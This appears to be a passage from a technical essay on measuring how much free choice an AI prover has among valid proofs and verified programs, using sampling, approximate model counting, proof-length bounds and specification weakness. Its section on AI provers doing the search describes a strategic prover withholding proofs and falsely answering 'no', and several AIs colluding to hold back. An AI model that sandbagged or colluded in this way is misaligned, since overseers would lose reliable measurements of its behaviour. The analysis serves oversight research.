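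Apart from sampling error, the effective number cannot exceed the number of valid proofs, and it equals that number only if the prover produces all of them equally often. For the earlier prover with eight valid proofs, one with probability 1/2 and seven with probability 1/14 each, the squared probabilities add up to 1/4 + 7/196 = 2/7. The effective number is therefore 3.5, or 1.8 bits, compared with a Shannon entropy of 2.4 bits and 3 bits of free choice. Gates stresses that larger samples make such an estimate more precise but do not remove this gap. In this case, listing the distinct proofs sampled would soon reveal all eight.

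An estimate based on repeats can fall far below the true number of bits. Suppose a prover returns one particular proof half the time and otherwise picks at random from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ others. The chance that two samples match is almost exactly 1/4, which gives an effective number of 4 proofs, or 2 bits, for a theorem with more than 1,000 bits of free choice. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), which uses repeats to test image generators, likewise warns that a few very likely outputs produce early repeats even when the generator can make a huge number of others.

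Large choices also require impractically many samples. According to *Practical Estimation of Renyi Entropy* (2020), the number needed grows like the square root of the effective number of proofs. An effective choice of 20 bits takes thousands of samples, and one of 100 bits takes more than 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Estimating the total number of possible outputs, including rare ones, takes even more samples. According to *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026), even the best methods need about k/log k samples for k outputs, or roughly 75,000 for 20 bits.

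If no two samples match, the formula would divide by zero, so *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) reports the number of samples instead. For proofs this is a sound lower bound, since 1,000 different valid proofs establish a free choice of at least log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Samples of long proofs will nearly always all differ when compared character by character.

Comparing proofs by their normal forms or the theorems they cite makes repeats more likely. Nikolaou asks whether k samples are k different proofs or one proof written k ways. He suggests reporting the number of distinct proofs among k samples alongside the usual pass rate, which records only whether at least one sample was valid. He would count proofs as the same if they differ only in wording or the size of their steps.

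### How training narrows the sample

Most AI provers learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to prove theorems and receives a reward for each valid proof. A model that always returns the same valid proof of a theorem gets the same reward as one that returns different valid proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues show that the usual training objective strongly discourages invalid outputs but barely discourages the loss of some valid ones. They asked one model trained this way for 16 proofs of a theorem and received 16 identical texts. The collision estimate from that sample is 0 bits, however many valid proofs the theorem has. A model they trained on an objective designed to preserve variety solved more problems within 256 attempts, although single attempts succeeded less often.

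In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) observed the same loss of diversity in models that shorten proofs. They compared a single attempt with the best of 32 on each proof from miniF2F, the set of competition problems. For a model trained on its own successful attempts, the extra attempts increased the average reduction in length by 23 percentage points. The gain was 7 points after reinforcement learning, and less than 1 after reinforcement learning on the test proofs themselves. The later models did better on the first attempt, but their other attempts added little new.

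Repeated sampling can even fail to find any proof of a theorem that the model can prove. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL on miniF2F's 244 test theorems. With a fixed prompt, the model proved 42 theorems within 32 attempts and no more within 64. When Burton varied the prompt by suggesting different first tactics, it proved 60 within 64 attempts. So the model could prove at least 18 theorems for which the fixed prompt had produced no proof. With 16 attempts, rewording the instruction left the number proved at 38, adding irrelevant comments cut it to 25, and suggesting first tactics raised it to 55.

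Burton attributes the narrowness to reinforcement learning, but the version of the model without it proved no theorems, so the training also gave the model its ability. All three studies used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in today's leading provers.

Sampling several provers with varied prompts and pooling the distinct valid proofs gives a better lower bound. No sample can provide an upper bound, because a prover with its own aims could withhold the proofs it intends to use later.

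## Counting valid proofs with random constraints

Sampling finds only the proofs that a prover outputs. Another method estimates the size of the whole set of valid outputs without listing it. It checks whether any valid output also meets certain randomly chosen conditions. The more conditions it takes to rule out every valid output, the larger the set probably is.

### Halving the set

A computer stores each output as a string of bits, and software can pad shorter outputs to the maximum length. A coin toss for each position in the string decides whether a random parity condition covers that position. One more toss decides whether the covered positions must contain an even or an odd number of 1s. For example, a condition on six-bit strings might require an even number of 1s in the first, fourth and sixth positions. The string 101001 has two 1s in those positions and passes, while 101101 has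 three and fails.

The final toss gives every output a 1/2 probability of passing, so each condition removes about half of the valid outputs. A fixed rule such as "the first bit must be 1" might remove all of them or none, because valid proofs of the same theorem may all begin with the same bit. Random parity conditions avoid this problem. Any two outputs differ in at least one position, and a separate toss decides whether the condition covers that position. As *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) explains, whether one output passes is therefore independent of whether the other does.

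Suppose a theorem has 1,000 valid proofs within the length limit. One condition leaves about 500, two leave about 250, and ten leave 1000/2¹⁰, or about one. The free choice is the base-2 logarithm of 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, which is close to the number of conditions needed to reduce the set to about one proof.

| Conditions | Proofs expected to remain | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|---|
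| 5 | 31 | at least 97% |
| 7 | 7.8 | at least 89% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 49 to 98% |
| 13 | 0.12 | 11 to 12% |
| 16 | 0.015 | 1.5% |

The ranges hold for any set of 1,000 proofs, however similar their texts are. In a single run, the largest number of conditions that some proof can meet is between 7 and 12 with at least 76% probability. The median of nine independent runs falls in that range more than 99% of the time.

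### From theory to ApproxMC

In 1983, Larry Stockmeyer laid the foundation for this approach by using random hash functions to sort the possible solutions into groups of roughly equal size, then estimating the total from a single group. Counting the solutions exactly is #P-complete, as is counting the possible orders of lemmas, but he proved that an approximate count needs only a manageable number of yes-or-no questions about whether a solution exists.

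In 1986 Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used random parity conditions to narrow a set of solutions to exactly one. Since they did not know the size of the set, they also chose the number of conditions at random. With 1,000 proofs and eleven conditions, the probability that exactly one proof remains is at least 1/4. They used the technique to show that finding a solution remains hard even when there is guaranteed to be at most one.

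Each check for a solution can itself be very hard. The method became practical as SAT solvers improved. These programs look for true-or-false values that make a propositional formula true. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi write in *Approximate Model Counting* that a 2006 version used parity conditions with such a solver but required the user to choose suitable settings. Their own program, ApproxMC, introduced in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), removed this requirement.

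A recent version, ApproxMC7, uses the largest number of conditions that a solution can meet. Pote, Meel and Yang (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting*, describe the algorithm, which works as follows for proofs:

1. Write a formula whose solutions are the valid proofs, and ask the solver whether it has any. If not, the count is 0.
2. Draw a numbered list of random parity conditions.
3. Find the largest m for which some valid proof meets the first m conditions. Try 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the solver answers no, then repeatedly halve the remaining gap.
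4. Estimate the number of proofs as 2ᵐ, multiplied by a constant that balances the risks of overestimating and underestimating.
5. If a single run is not reliable enough, repeat steps 2 to 4 with new conditions and take the median.

With 1,000 proofs, the solver might answer yes for 1, 2, 4 and 8 conditions, no for 16 and 12, yes for 10 and no for 11. The search then stops at m = 10 after eight solver calls. It can skip numbers because adding a condition never brings back a proof that an earlier one removed.

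Other versions of ApproxMC stop earlier and list the remaining solutions. With typical settings, they add conditions until fewer than 72 remain. Four conditions leave about 62 of the 1,000 proofs. If the solver finds 59, the estimate is 59 × 2⁴ = 944 proofs, or 9.88 bits.

### Accuracy and speed

The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. If N is the true number of solutions and c is the estimate, ApproxMC guarantees that

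N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The error in bits is then at most log₂(1 + ε), whatever the size of N. With ε = 0.8, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8, or 0.85 bits.

ApproxMC7 requires ε to be greater than 1. Pote and colleagues tested it with ε = 13, which allows the count to be wrong by up to a factor of 14. This is an error of only 3.8 bits, so a free choice of 1,000 bits would be estimated at between 996.2 and 1,003.8, though a factor of 14 would be too imprecise for many other purposes. With this tolerance, one run gives at least 80% confidence and the median of 11 runs gives 99.9%.

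If an error of 3.8 bits is too large, one can count groups of proofs instead of single proofs. A theorem with 1,000 valid proofs has 1,000⁴ ordered groups of four, allowing repeats, and the logarithm of that number is four times the logarithm of 1,000. Dividing the estimated logarithm by four also divides its error by four, to less than 1 bit, but the formula must be four times as long. Stockmeyer described this method in 1983.

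The coarser tolerance saves a lot of work. For one problem with about 13,000 variables, ApproxMC7 called the solver 17 times, compared with 336 times for ApproxMC6 at the same tolerance. With 100 seconds per problem, ApproxMC7 solved 1,072 of 2,247 problems and ApproxMC6 solved 801. Pote and colleagues compared ApproxMC7's estimates with exact counts on 698 problems. The estimates were wrong by more than a factor of 14 on 6% of them, though the guarantee allowed 20%, and the typical error was a factor of about 2.6, or 1.4 bits.

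*Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (Lei, Takisaka and colleagues, 2025) improved the internal settings of ApproxMC6. With ε = 0.8, 99.9% confidence and a limit of 5,000 seconds, the improved version solved 1,964 of 2,690 problems. Its average error was 2.7%, or about 0.04 bits.

Approximate counters don't always outperform exact ones. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026), the exact counter Ganak solved 721 problems and the approximate counter ApproxMC solved 579. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), Ganak solved 424 of 960 problems about simple neural networks and ApproxMC solved 770.

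The number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. Chakraborty and colleagues report that by 2019, approximate counters could handle some problems with half a million variables in under two hours.

### Turning a proof checker into a formula

To use such a counter on proofs, someone must translate "this text is a proof of T of length at most n" into propositional logic. The formula needs one variable for each bit of the text and many helper variables that record each step of the checker's run. A solution is a text with a record of the checker accepting it.

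The helper variables must not add to the count. If one of them could be either true or false for the same text, the counter would count that text twice. *CSB* (Shaw and Meel, 2026) describes a counter that avoids this for problems about fixed-width binary numbers, which are common in cryptography and software verification. Its translation makes the original bits determine every helper variable, so the count stays the same. It also tracks the original bits so that the counter can apply parity conditions only to them. The tool solved 640 of 661 problems, compared with 111 for an earlier approximate counter.

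The formula for a Lean proof would be enormous. In Shaw and Meel's translation, a single multiplication of two 64-bit numbers produces 64² = 4,096 intermediate products. Suppose the kernel needs a million machine instructions to check a short proof, and each instruction takes 1,000 helper variables. The formula would then have a billion variables, 2,000 times as many as the large problems of 2019. It would also have to include every library result that the proof might cite. Counting tactic scripts instead of proof terms would require translating Lean's tactics as well.

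Parity conditions are also harder to solve on long texts. At 7 bits per character, an 800-character proof has 5,600 bits, and the average condition covers half of them. Solvers slow down as conditions get longer and more numerous, and a proof with 500 bits of free choice would need about 500 conditions.

*zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) addresses the related problem of convincing others that you have a Lean proof without revealing it. Like counting, this requires expressing Lean's checks in a form another system can process. But the person already has the proof, so the system only has to confirm that one text passes, whereas a counter has to search all possible texts.

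Translation is much easier for resolution, a simple proof system for showing that a set of propositional statements is contradictory. Its only rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x", and a proof ends when it reaches a contradiction. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) discusses formulas that describe all the resolution proofs of a given length. In a common version, each pair of lines has a variable that records whether the later line uses the earlier one, so doubling the length of the proof roughly quadruples the number of these variables.

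*How To Discover Short, Shorter, and the Shortest Proofs of Unsatisfiability* (Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three statements: "x or not y", "not x" and "y". The shortest proofs have five lines: the three statements, one intermediate result and the contradiction. The intermediate result can be "not y" or "x", and each choice allows eight valid orders for the lines. This gives 16 proofs of this length, or 4 bits, and four parity conditions would leave one on average. If the order of the lines doesn't matter, there are only two proofs, or 1 bit.

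People who search for the shortest proof often add rules that exclude reorderings, because these waste solving time. When proofs are being counted, such rules are appropriate only if the reader cannot see the order. Sidorov and colleagues report that, even with such rules, an earlier method that used a SAT solver to find the shortest resolution proof was feasible only for formulas of up to about a dozen statements. That method tries one length after another, and the solver has to show that no proof exists at each length that is too short. Counting also requires negative results of this kind.

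Counting all valid proofs this way is therefore realistic for very small problems in simple proof systems, but currently not for Lean proofs of several hundred lines. Counting combinations from a fixed menu of options, such as names, tactics and lemma orders, is more practical if one can write down which options work together. The formula then describes those rules instead of the kernel, and the result is a lower bound on the free choice.

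### When an AI prover does the searching

An AI prover could replace the solver. The user would give it the theorem and the random conditions and ask for a valid proof that meets them. A proof checker and a count of 1s would confirm any proof it returned, and nobody would need to translate the kernel into a formula.

Paul Christiano proposed a procedure of this kind in the forum post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). A fresh AI answers each question, and a filter checks its proof and reveals only whether it found one. The first search finds a suitable length for the proof, and the second finds how many random conditions a proof of that length can meet. He estimated that about 80 questions would be enough for a proof a trillion bits long. He wanted a proof that the AI had not picked, but the second search also estimates the number of proofs.

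Only a "yes" comes with a proof, which is a weakness of this method because the AI may answer "no" when it has failed to find a proof or is withholding one. Even an honest prover can fail to find one. If it generates proofs and tests them, it needs about 2ᵐ attempts to meet m conditions, so a million attempts get it to about 20 conditions. The estimate is then about 20 bits, even if the theorem has thousands of bits of free choice.

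A strategic prover can make the estimate as low as it likes. For the theorem with 1,000 valid proofs, it could secretly select eight and deliver a proof only when one of the eight meets the conditions. Its answers would match those of an honest prover that could find only those eight, so the estimate would be about 3 bits instead of 10. Repeating the test with new conditions would not help, because ApproxMC's guarantee covers bad luck in drawing the conditions and assumes that every "no" is correct.

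Christiano hoped to prevent this with incentives. Each AI would care most about its own reward, which it would receive only if it found a proof. Commenters objected that the AIs might hold back together, even without communicating, if each expected the others to reason the same way. Christiano later added a note that the scheme does not work. Using several different provers can still help, since one prover's success disproves another's "no", but it would not reveal a refusal that all of them shared.

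A prover cannot inflate the estimate as easily. If a theorem has N valid proofs, the chance that at least one of them meets all m random conditions is at most N/2ᵐ. With 1,000 valid proofs and 20 conditions, that is less than 0.1%. If the prover produces a valid proof that meets all m conditions, the user can therefore conclude with 99.9% confidence that the free choice is at least m − 10 bits. This bound holds only if the user draws the conditions at random after fixing the theorem and the length limit, and draws only once. If the prover may choose among 16 draws, the bound falls by 4 bits.

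This lower bound can be much higher than one obtained by sampling. Finding a thousand different proofs establishes only about 10 bits of free choice, while finding a single proof that meets 510 random conditions would establish 500.

An upper bound requires evidence for the "no" answers. Many SAT solvers can record how they ruled out every solution, and a separate program can check this record, called a certificate. On the 960 neural-network problems, a specialized version of ApproxMC solved 868 without certificates and 832 with them. A user who has a certificate doesn't need to trust whoever did the search, so even an AI prover could supply it. But the certificate applies to the translated formula, which is too large in the case of ordinary Lean proofs. For those, an AI's answers can raise the lower bound, but the upper bound has to come from an enforced limit on the proof's length or code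 length.

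## How free choice grows with proof length

Once a theorem has a proof, the free choice in proving it normally grows linearly with the length limit. It cannot grow faster, because the limit caps the number of possible texts. It rarely grows more slowly, because a prover can fill spare length with material that leaves the proof valid.

### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose the proof language has s symbols. There are sⁿ texts of exactly n symbols and fewer than 2sⁿ texts of at most n symbols, so the free choice for any theorem is below

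n log₂ s + 1.

With the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, each further character raises this ceiling by about 6.6 bits.

For the lower bound, let n₀ be the length of the theorem's shortest proof. Suppose a piece of filler is l symbols long and comes in m versions, and the prover can insert it any number of times without making the proof invalid. The number of pieces that fit is k, which is (n − n₀)/l rounded down. The prover can choose the version of each piece independently, so there are at least mᵏ valid proofs and the free choice is at least

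k log₂ m.

In the long run, this adds (log₂ m)/l bits per symbol.

In Lean, the line `have : 7 = 7 := rfl` proves a fact that the rest of the script can ignore. It takes 22 characters with its indentation and line break, and its repeated digit can be any of ten, so the line gives (log₂ 10)/22 = 0.15 bits of free choice per character. The table compares this rate with those of other kinds of filler.

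| Filler | Characters added | Versions | Bits per character | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another character in a comment | 1 | 95 | 6.6 | Deleting comments |
| Another letter in the name of an unused claim | 1 | 26 | 4.7 | Standardizing names |
| Another unused line such as the one above | 22 | 10 | 0.15 | Deleting unused claims |
| Another detour through a ≤ a or c ≤ c | 31 | 2 | 0.03 | Nothing in the usual simplification rules |

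The detours in the last row extend a proof of a ≤ c with `Nat.le_trans`. The prover can put a ≤ a before the proof or c ≤ c after it, and both add the same number of characters.

If the reader sees comments, the two bounds are nearly equal, because the prover can choose almost every character of a comment freely. Cleaning up the text lowers the guaranteed rate from 6.6 to 0.03 bits per character, but free choice still grows linearly with proof length. These rates are minimums, since each row covers only one kind of filler.

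### Exact growth rates for lambda terms

Mathematicians have calculated exactly how fast the number of lambda terms grows with their size. Lambda terms are the basic expressions underlying proof terms such as Lean's, and they consist of variables, functions and applications of one term to another. Numbering the variables by position removes the choice of names.

In *Counting Terms in the Binary Lambda Calculus*, Grygiel and Lescanne (2014) measured terms by their length in a binary code devised by John Tromp. A function starts with 00, an application starts with 01, and a variable is a row of 1s followed by a 0. The number of 1s shows which enclosing function introduces the variable. A term is closed if every variable in it belongs to a function inside the term. The only closed term of four bits is 0010, the function that returns its input, while there are 431 closed terms of exactly 19 bits.

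For large n, the number of all terms of exactly n bits is close to

1.022 × 1.9634ⁿ / n^(3/2).

The base-2 logarithm of the number of n-bit lambda terms is about 0.973n − 1.5 log₂ n. For 1,000-bit terms this is 958 bits, so the rules for forming a term remove only 42 bits of free choice. Grygiel and Lescanne conjectured that closed terms become a vanishing share of all terms as n grows. *Enumerating Lambda Terms by Weighted Length of Their De Bruijn Representation* (Bodini, Gittenberger and Gołębiewski, 2017) disproved this by showing that the number of closed terms has the same exponential and n^(−3/2) factors as the number of all terms.

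Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorics of λ-terms*, counted building blocks instead of bits. Each function and each application counts as 1, and a variable counts as 1 plus the number of functions between it and the one that introduces it. Let Lₙ be the number of terms of size n. Such a term is a function with a body of size n − 1, an application of two terms whose sizes add up to n − 1, or the one variable of size n. Therefore

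Lₙ = Lₙ₋₁ + (L₁Lₙ₋₂ + L₂Lₙ₋₃ + … + Lₙ₋₂L₁) + 1.

Starting from L₁ = 1, this gives 2, 4, 9, 22 and 57 terms for the next five sizes. The ratio between successive counts approaches 3.383.

| Measure of size | Terms counted | Growth factor per unit | Bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits in Tromp's code | All terms | 1.963 | 0.97 |
| Building blocks | All terms | 3.383 | 1.76 |
| Building blocks | Normal forms only | 3 | 1.58 |
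| Building blocks, with variables costing 1 less | All terms | 6.566 | 2.72 |

Allowing only normal forms lowers the rate by about 10%. Requiring terms to be closed has an even smaller effect. About 12.8% of large terms are closed, so the requirement removes about 3 bits regardless of length.

Free choice can grow faster than linearly if the size measure ignores part of the text. Grygiel and Lescanne note that the number of terms grows faster than any exponential if every variable has the same size, no matter how far it is from the function that introduces it. A long term can contain many functions that a variable could refer to, and referring to a distant one does not make the term larger.

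The growth rates in the table are for all terms, most of which prove nothing. Bendkowski and colleagues show that almost every large term contains any given small term, including one that applies itself to itself, which simple type systems reject. An even smaller share of terms are valid proofs of a particular theorem.

### Normal proofs of a single formula

The linear lower bound depends on at least two versions of some filler. If simplification removes all filler, or leaves only one version, free choice grows more slowly or not at all. This happens for some formulas of propositional logic when the reader sees only normal forms.

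In 1979, Ben-Yelles solved the problem of counting the closed normal terms of a given type, which amounts to counting the normal proofs of a formula built from "implies". David and Zaionc extended such counts to other connectives. In one of their examples the goal is A, and the available assumptions are:

- C, twice
- C and C together give A
- A and B together give A
- B and C together give C
- B and C together give B

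Nothing gives B unless B is already available, so the last three rules are useless. A proof of A must therefore use the rule that takes C twice, and each C can come from either copy. That makes four normal proofs, or 2 bits, for any length limit large enough to include them all.

The number of proofs becomes infinite if proof search leads from a goal back to the same goal with the same assumptions. A prover can then repeat this loop as often as the length limit allows. In the earlier example with the assumptions p and "p implies p", a limit of 1,000 applications gave about 10 bits, and doubling the limit adds only one more bit.

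Adding a second copy of "p implies p" makes free choice grow linearly with proof length. The prover can use either copy at each application, so there are 2ᵏ proofs with k applications. With at most 1,000 applications, there are now 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1 proofs, or about 1,001 bits of free choice.

Deciding whether a formula has infinitely many normal proofs can be hard. David and Zaionc cite a result by Hirokawa that, for formulas built only from "implies", this question is as hard as any that a computer can answer using polynomial memory. Lean proofs about numbers are a simpler case because library lemmas such as a ≤ a provide many loops.

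### All short proofs from three axioms

*My contribution to Metamath's mmsolitaire project* (Discher, 2022) gives figures from a search through all proofs of up to 29 symbols in a very small but complete proof system. The system has three axioms about "implies" and "not", and its only rule derives q from p and "p implies q". A proof is a string in which 1, 2 and 3 stand for the axioms and D applies the rule to the two proofs that follow it. For example, DD211 proves "p implies p".

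With four symbols, the general ceiling at length 29 is about 58 bits. Requiring every D to have two inputs leaves 3.8 × 10¹³ strings, or 45.1 bits. Discher's program avoided most of these by keeping only one proof for each conclusion and building longer proofs from those. At length 29 it tried 25.6 million strings. Of these, 10.6 million were invalid, and 11.5 million proved something no more general than a formula that already had a proof at least as short. The other 3,449,251 had new conclusions, three times as many as at length 27.

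These are proofs of different theorems, but they also give a lower bound for a single theorem, because any valid proof can serve as filler. Let y be a proof of the theorem and x any other proof. Then the string

DDD21D1xy

proves the same theorem as y. The part D1x proves "q implies X", where X is the conclusion of x. Combining this with D21 gives "q implies q", and the D at the front applies that to y, which returns the conclusion of y. The proof x leaves no trace in the result.

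If x is one of the 3,449,251 kept proofs of length 29, the insertion adds 36 symbols and 21.7 bits of free choice, or 0.60 bits per symbol. The prover can repeat the insertion with a new x each time, so the free choice for every theorem of this system grows by at least 0.60 bits per symbol in the long run. It grows by at most 1.79 bits per symbol, because that is the long-run growth rate for all well-formed strings.

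The same argument works in Lean, where a script can prove any other theorem and leave it unused. So for a reader who sees unused claims, the free choice for one theorem grows nearly as fast as the logarithm of the number of all valid proofs.

The growth rate depends on the axioms. The sizes of the stored collections, given on the page for xamidi's *pmGenerator*, are a rough guide to it. With the three axioms, the newest file is 3.37 times as large as the one before, for an increase of two symbols in length. The factor is 1.70 for a single axiom found by Carew Meredith and 1.26 for one of Walsh's single axioms.

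### The length needed and the length used

The lower bound grows with the spare length, which is the length limit minus the length of the theorem's shortest proof. The length of a delivered proof is weak evidence of how long the shortest one is.

In 1936, Jan Łukasiewicz proved that a single axiom is enough to derive every law about "implies" alone. Written out in full, his proof has 585 steps, according to *CD Tools* (2022). Meredith's revision from the early 1960s has 669, and a program later found a proof with 92. If each repeated part counts only once, the three proofs have 34, 33 and 29 steps, so Meredith's is longer than Łukasiewicz's when written out in full but shorter when repeats are ignored. General-purpose automated provers had found proofs much longer than those of the two logicians, as Wernhard and Bibel (2023) note in *Investigations into Proof Structures*.

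Lower bounds on how long a proof must be are usually weak. *Application for a Computing Time Project on the RWTH Compute Cluster* (Discher, 2026) reports on a challenge to shorten a collection of proofs from seven single axioms. Within a year, the total length of the best known proofs fell from 22,561 steps to 18,547, but the best lower bound is only 3,913. Sixteen of the proofs are known to be as short as possible. The others could together be several times as long as necessary.

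AI-written Lean proofs contain a lot of removable text. In October 2025, Gu and colleagues shortened proofs from the miniF2F and PutnamBench benchmarks. Their system, ProofOptimizer, first deletes tactics that change nothing. A language model then proposes shorter versions, Lean checks them, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round. They ran six rounds with 64 attempts each and two more with 1,024 each.

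*Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) started from the same proofs and measured length the same way. It gave a general-purpose model access to 9,237 rewriting strategies and allowed about 30 model calls per proof.

| Benchmark | Proofs | Average tokens before | After ProofOptimizer | Average reduction per proof, ProofOptimizer | Average reduction per proof, Lean Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
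| miniF2F | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| PutnamBench | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% | 70.4% |

The average length on miniF2F fell by 78%, less than the average reduction per proof, because longer proofs shrank by a smaller percentage. On PutnamBench, Lean Refactor shortened proofs considerably more than ProofOptimizer did, so many of ProofOptimizer's results were still far from the shortest possible, and Lean Refactor's may be too.

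Lean Refactor also shortened AI-written proofs of two problems from the 2025 Putnam competition by 79%, but it shortened proofs from four research libraries by only 20 to 34%. The difference fits Aryal's finding that AI-written proofs contain more superfluous claims than human ones. The research proofs may also be harder to shorten because they depend on many other results in their projects.

At 7 bits per token, the rate Aryal measured for OpenAI's library, 334 tokens carry about 2,300 bits and 75 tokens carry 525. These totals are only illustrative, because the studies split text into tokens differently. Aryal splits long names into several tokens, whereas Gu and colleagues use a measure that does not penalize long names, so one of their tokens may carry more than 7 bits. The totals also include everything the theorem forces, so they do not measure free choice.

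### What a length cap leaves open

Shortening a proof shows that the theorem can be proved in fewer tokens than the prover used, but it limits the prover's free choice only if the person requesting the proof enforces a lower cap. Suppose a theorem has a 75-token proof and the cap is 334 tokens. An unused line such as `have : 7 = 7 := rfl` takes at most eight tokens, so 32 of these lines fit into the 259 spare tokens. Each line can use any of ten digits, so the free choice is at least 32 × log₂ 10, or 106 bits. Lowering the cap to 75 tokens would leave no room for these lines.

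The cap must count everything the reader receives. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) uses a benchmark's rule that counts an unbroken run of letters, digits, dots, underscores and apostrophes as one token and ignores comments. This rule is sensible for comparing proofs, but a cap of 75 such tokens would still allow names and comments of any length, so a reader who sees them could receive any of infinitely many valid texts. A cap in characters avoids this, as does standardizing the names and deleting the comments before anyone reads the proof.

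Even a cap equal to the length of the shortest proof can leave some choice, because several proofs may share that length. The resolution example with three statements has 16 shortest proofs, which gives 4 bits of choice. Names can add more. If the shortest Lean script gives ten claims different one-letter names, choosing the letters adds 44 bits without lengthening the script.

Discher found many formulas with several equally short known proofs. If a formula has t shortest proofs and a longer proof uses it u times, the prover can choose one of the t proofs at each use. That gives tᵘ proofs of the same total length, or u log₂ t bits of free choice. Two shortest proofs and 20 uses give 20 bits. In Discher's notation, the prover writes out the formula's proof at every use, but in Lean the prover could prove the formula once as a lemma and cite it 20 times, which would leave only 1 bit of this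 choice.

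## Verified programs: loose specifications and equivalent implementations

The free choice in a verified program has two parts. Behavioural choice is the freedom to choose among the outputs its specification allows. Implementation choice is the freedom to write the same behaviour in different code. The program's proof adds choice only for someone who reads it.

### Behaviour that the specification leaves open

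Suppose a function takes a list of three bits, x₁, x₂, x₃, and must return the position p of a largest element. The specification requires xⱼ ≤ xₚ for every position j. For five of the eight possible lists, there is a tie for the largest element, so more than one position is valid.

| Lists | Valid positions for each list | Ways to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 111 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
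| 001, 010, 100 | 1 | 1 |

The prover can therefore choose among 9 × 8 = 72 functions, which gives 6.2 bits. If the function only had to return one of the three positions, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 functions, or 12.7 bits. Adding the condition that xⱼ < xₚ for every j before p to the original specification means the function must return the position of the first largest element, which leaves one function and 0 bits of behavioural choice.

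In general, if the specification allows a(x) outputs for input x, the behavioural choice is the sum of log₂ a(x) over all inputs. This sum grows quickly because each extra element doubles the number of lists. The same specification leaves 16.3 bits of choice for lists of four bits and 2,293 bits for lists of ten. With 95 possible characters at each position, the choice among programs of up to 100 characters is at most 657 bits, so these programs can implement only a tiny fraction of the valid functions on ten-bit lists.

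A specification also has a precondition, which states the inputs the program must handle, while the postcondition covers the outputs. A precondition that excludes too much adds choice, because the program may do anything on the excluded inputs. If the precondition wrongly excluded the list 100, the function could return any of the three positions for that list, and the number of valid functions would rise from 72 to 216 (7.8 bits).

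### How often specifications are too weak

*DafnyCert* (2026), which deals with the verification language Dafny, calls a specification weak if two verified implementations can return different outputs for the same valid input. By this definition, a specification is weak exactly when it leaves more than 0 bits of behavioural choice. A weak specification is not necessarily faulty, since someone who asks for a largest element may be happy with any of several tied elements.

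*SpecAgent* (2026) describes a way to test for this in C programs. A small test program calls a function twice with the same arguments and asserts that the results are equal. The verifier uses only the function's specification, not its code, so it can prove the assertion only if the specification determines the result. For the list 110, the specification with ties would allow position 1 on one call and position 2 on the other, so the proof would fail. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the verifier may have failed to find a proof that exists.

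Most studies of AI-written code address the narrower question of whether a specification accepts something the person asking would call wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the one with three bits. A function must find the leftmost 20 in the sorted list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from 0, the answer is 1, but a specification that omits "leftmost" also accepts 2 and 3, which leaves 1.6 bits of choice for this list alone. The researchers had six models write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems, then tested these on contestants' inputs and outputs, including wrong answers from real submissions.

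Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used a similar test in *VeriContest*, their benchmark of 1,006 contest problems with expert-reviewed specifications. They turned most of the postconditions into programs and ran these on incorrect outputs. The postcondition for finding the first and last positions of a value in a list accepted −9 and −8. Zhang and Zhai (2026) used another such test in *POSTCONDBENCH*. They asked models to write postconditions for 420 pieces of code from open-source projects, then checked whether these would catch deliberately broken versions.

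Two studies relied on human inspection. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had models write verified programs for thousands of given specifications and inspected a random sample of the successes. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) compares the specifications of 298 verified C programs with the original requirements, clause by clause. An auditor who had not seen the automatic checker's accept-or-reject decisions agreed with 290 of them.

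| Study | Specifications checked | Share found too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Reviewed by experts | 6% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Sample from solved tasks | about 9% |
| *From Natural Language to Verified C* | C programs that passed verification | 17% (includes contradictions) |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Accepted every valid example | 6% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Accepted every valid example | 13% |
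| Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex | Accepted every valid example | 25% |
| Zhang and Zhai, GPT-5 | Held on correct code | 47% |
| Zhang and Zhai, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Held on correct code | 67% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Zhang and Zhai use a demanding standard, counting a postcondition as too weak if it fails to reject even one of about 24 broken versions. Some of the weak specifications that Agarwal and colleagues found accept invalid inputs, which gives the prover no extra choice because the program must work on those inputs too. Tests can also undercount weak specifications, because they miss any weakness that no test case touches. All the models in the table are older than the best current ones.

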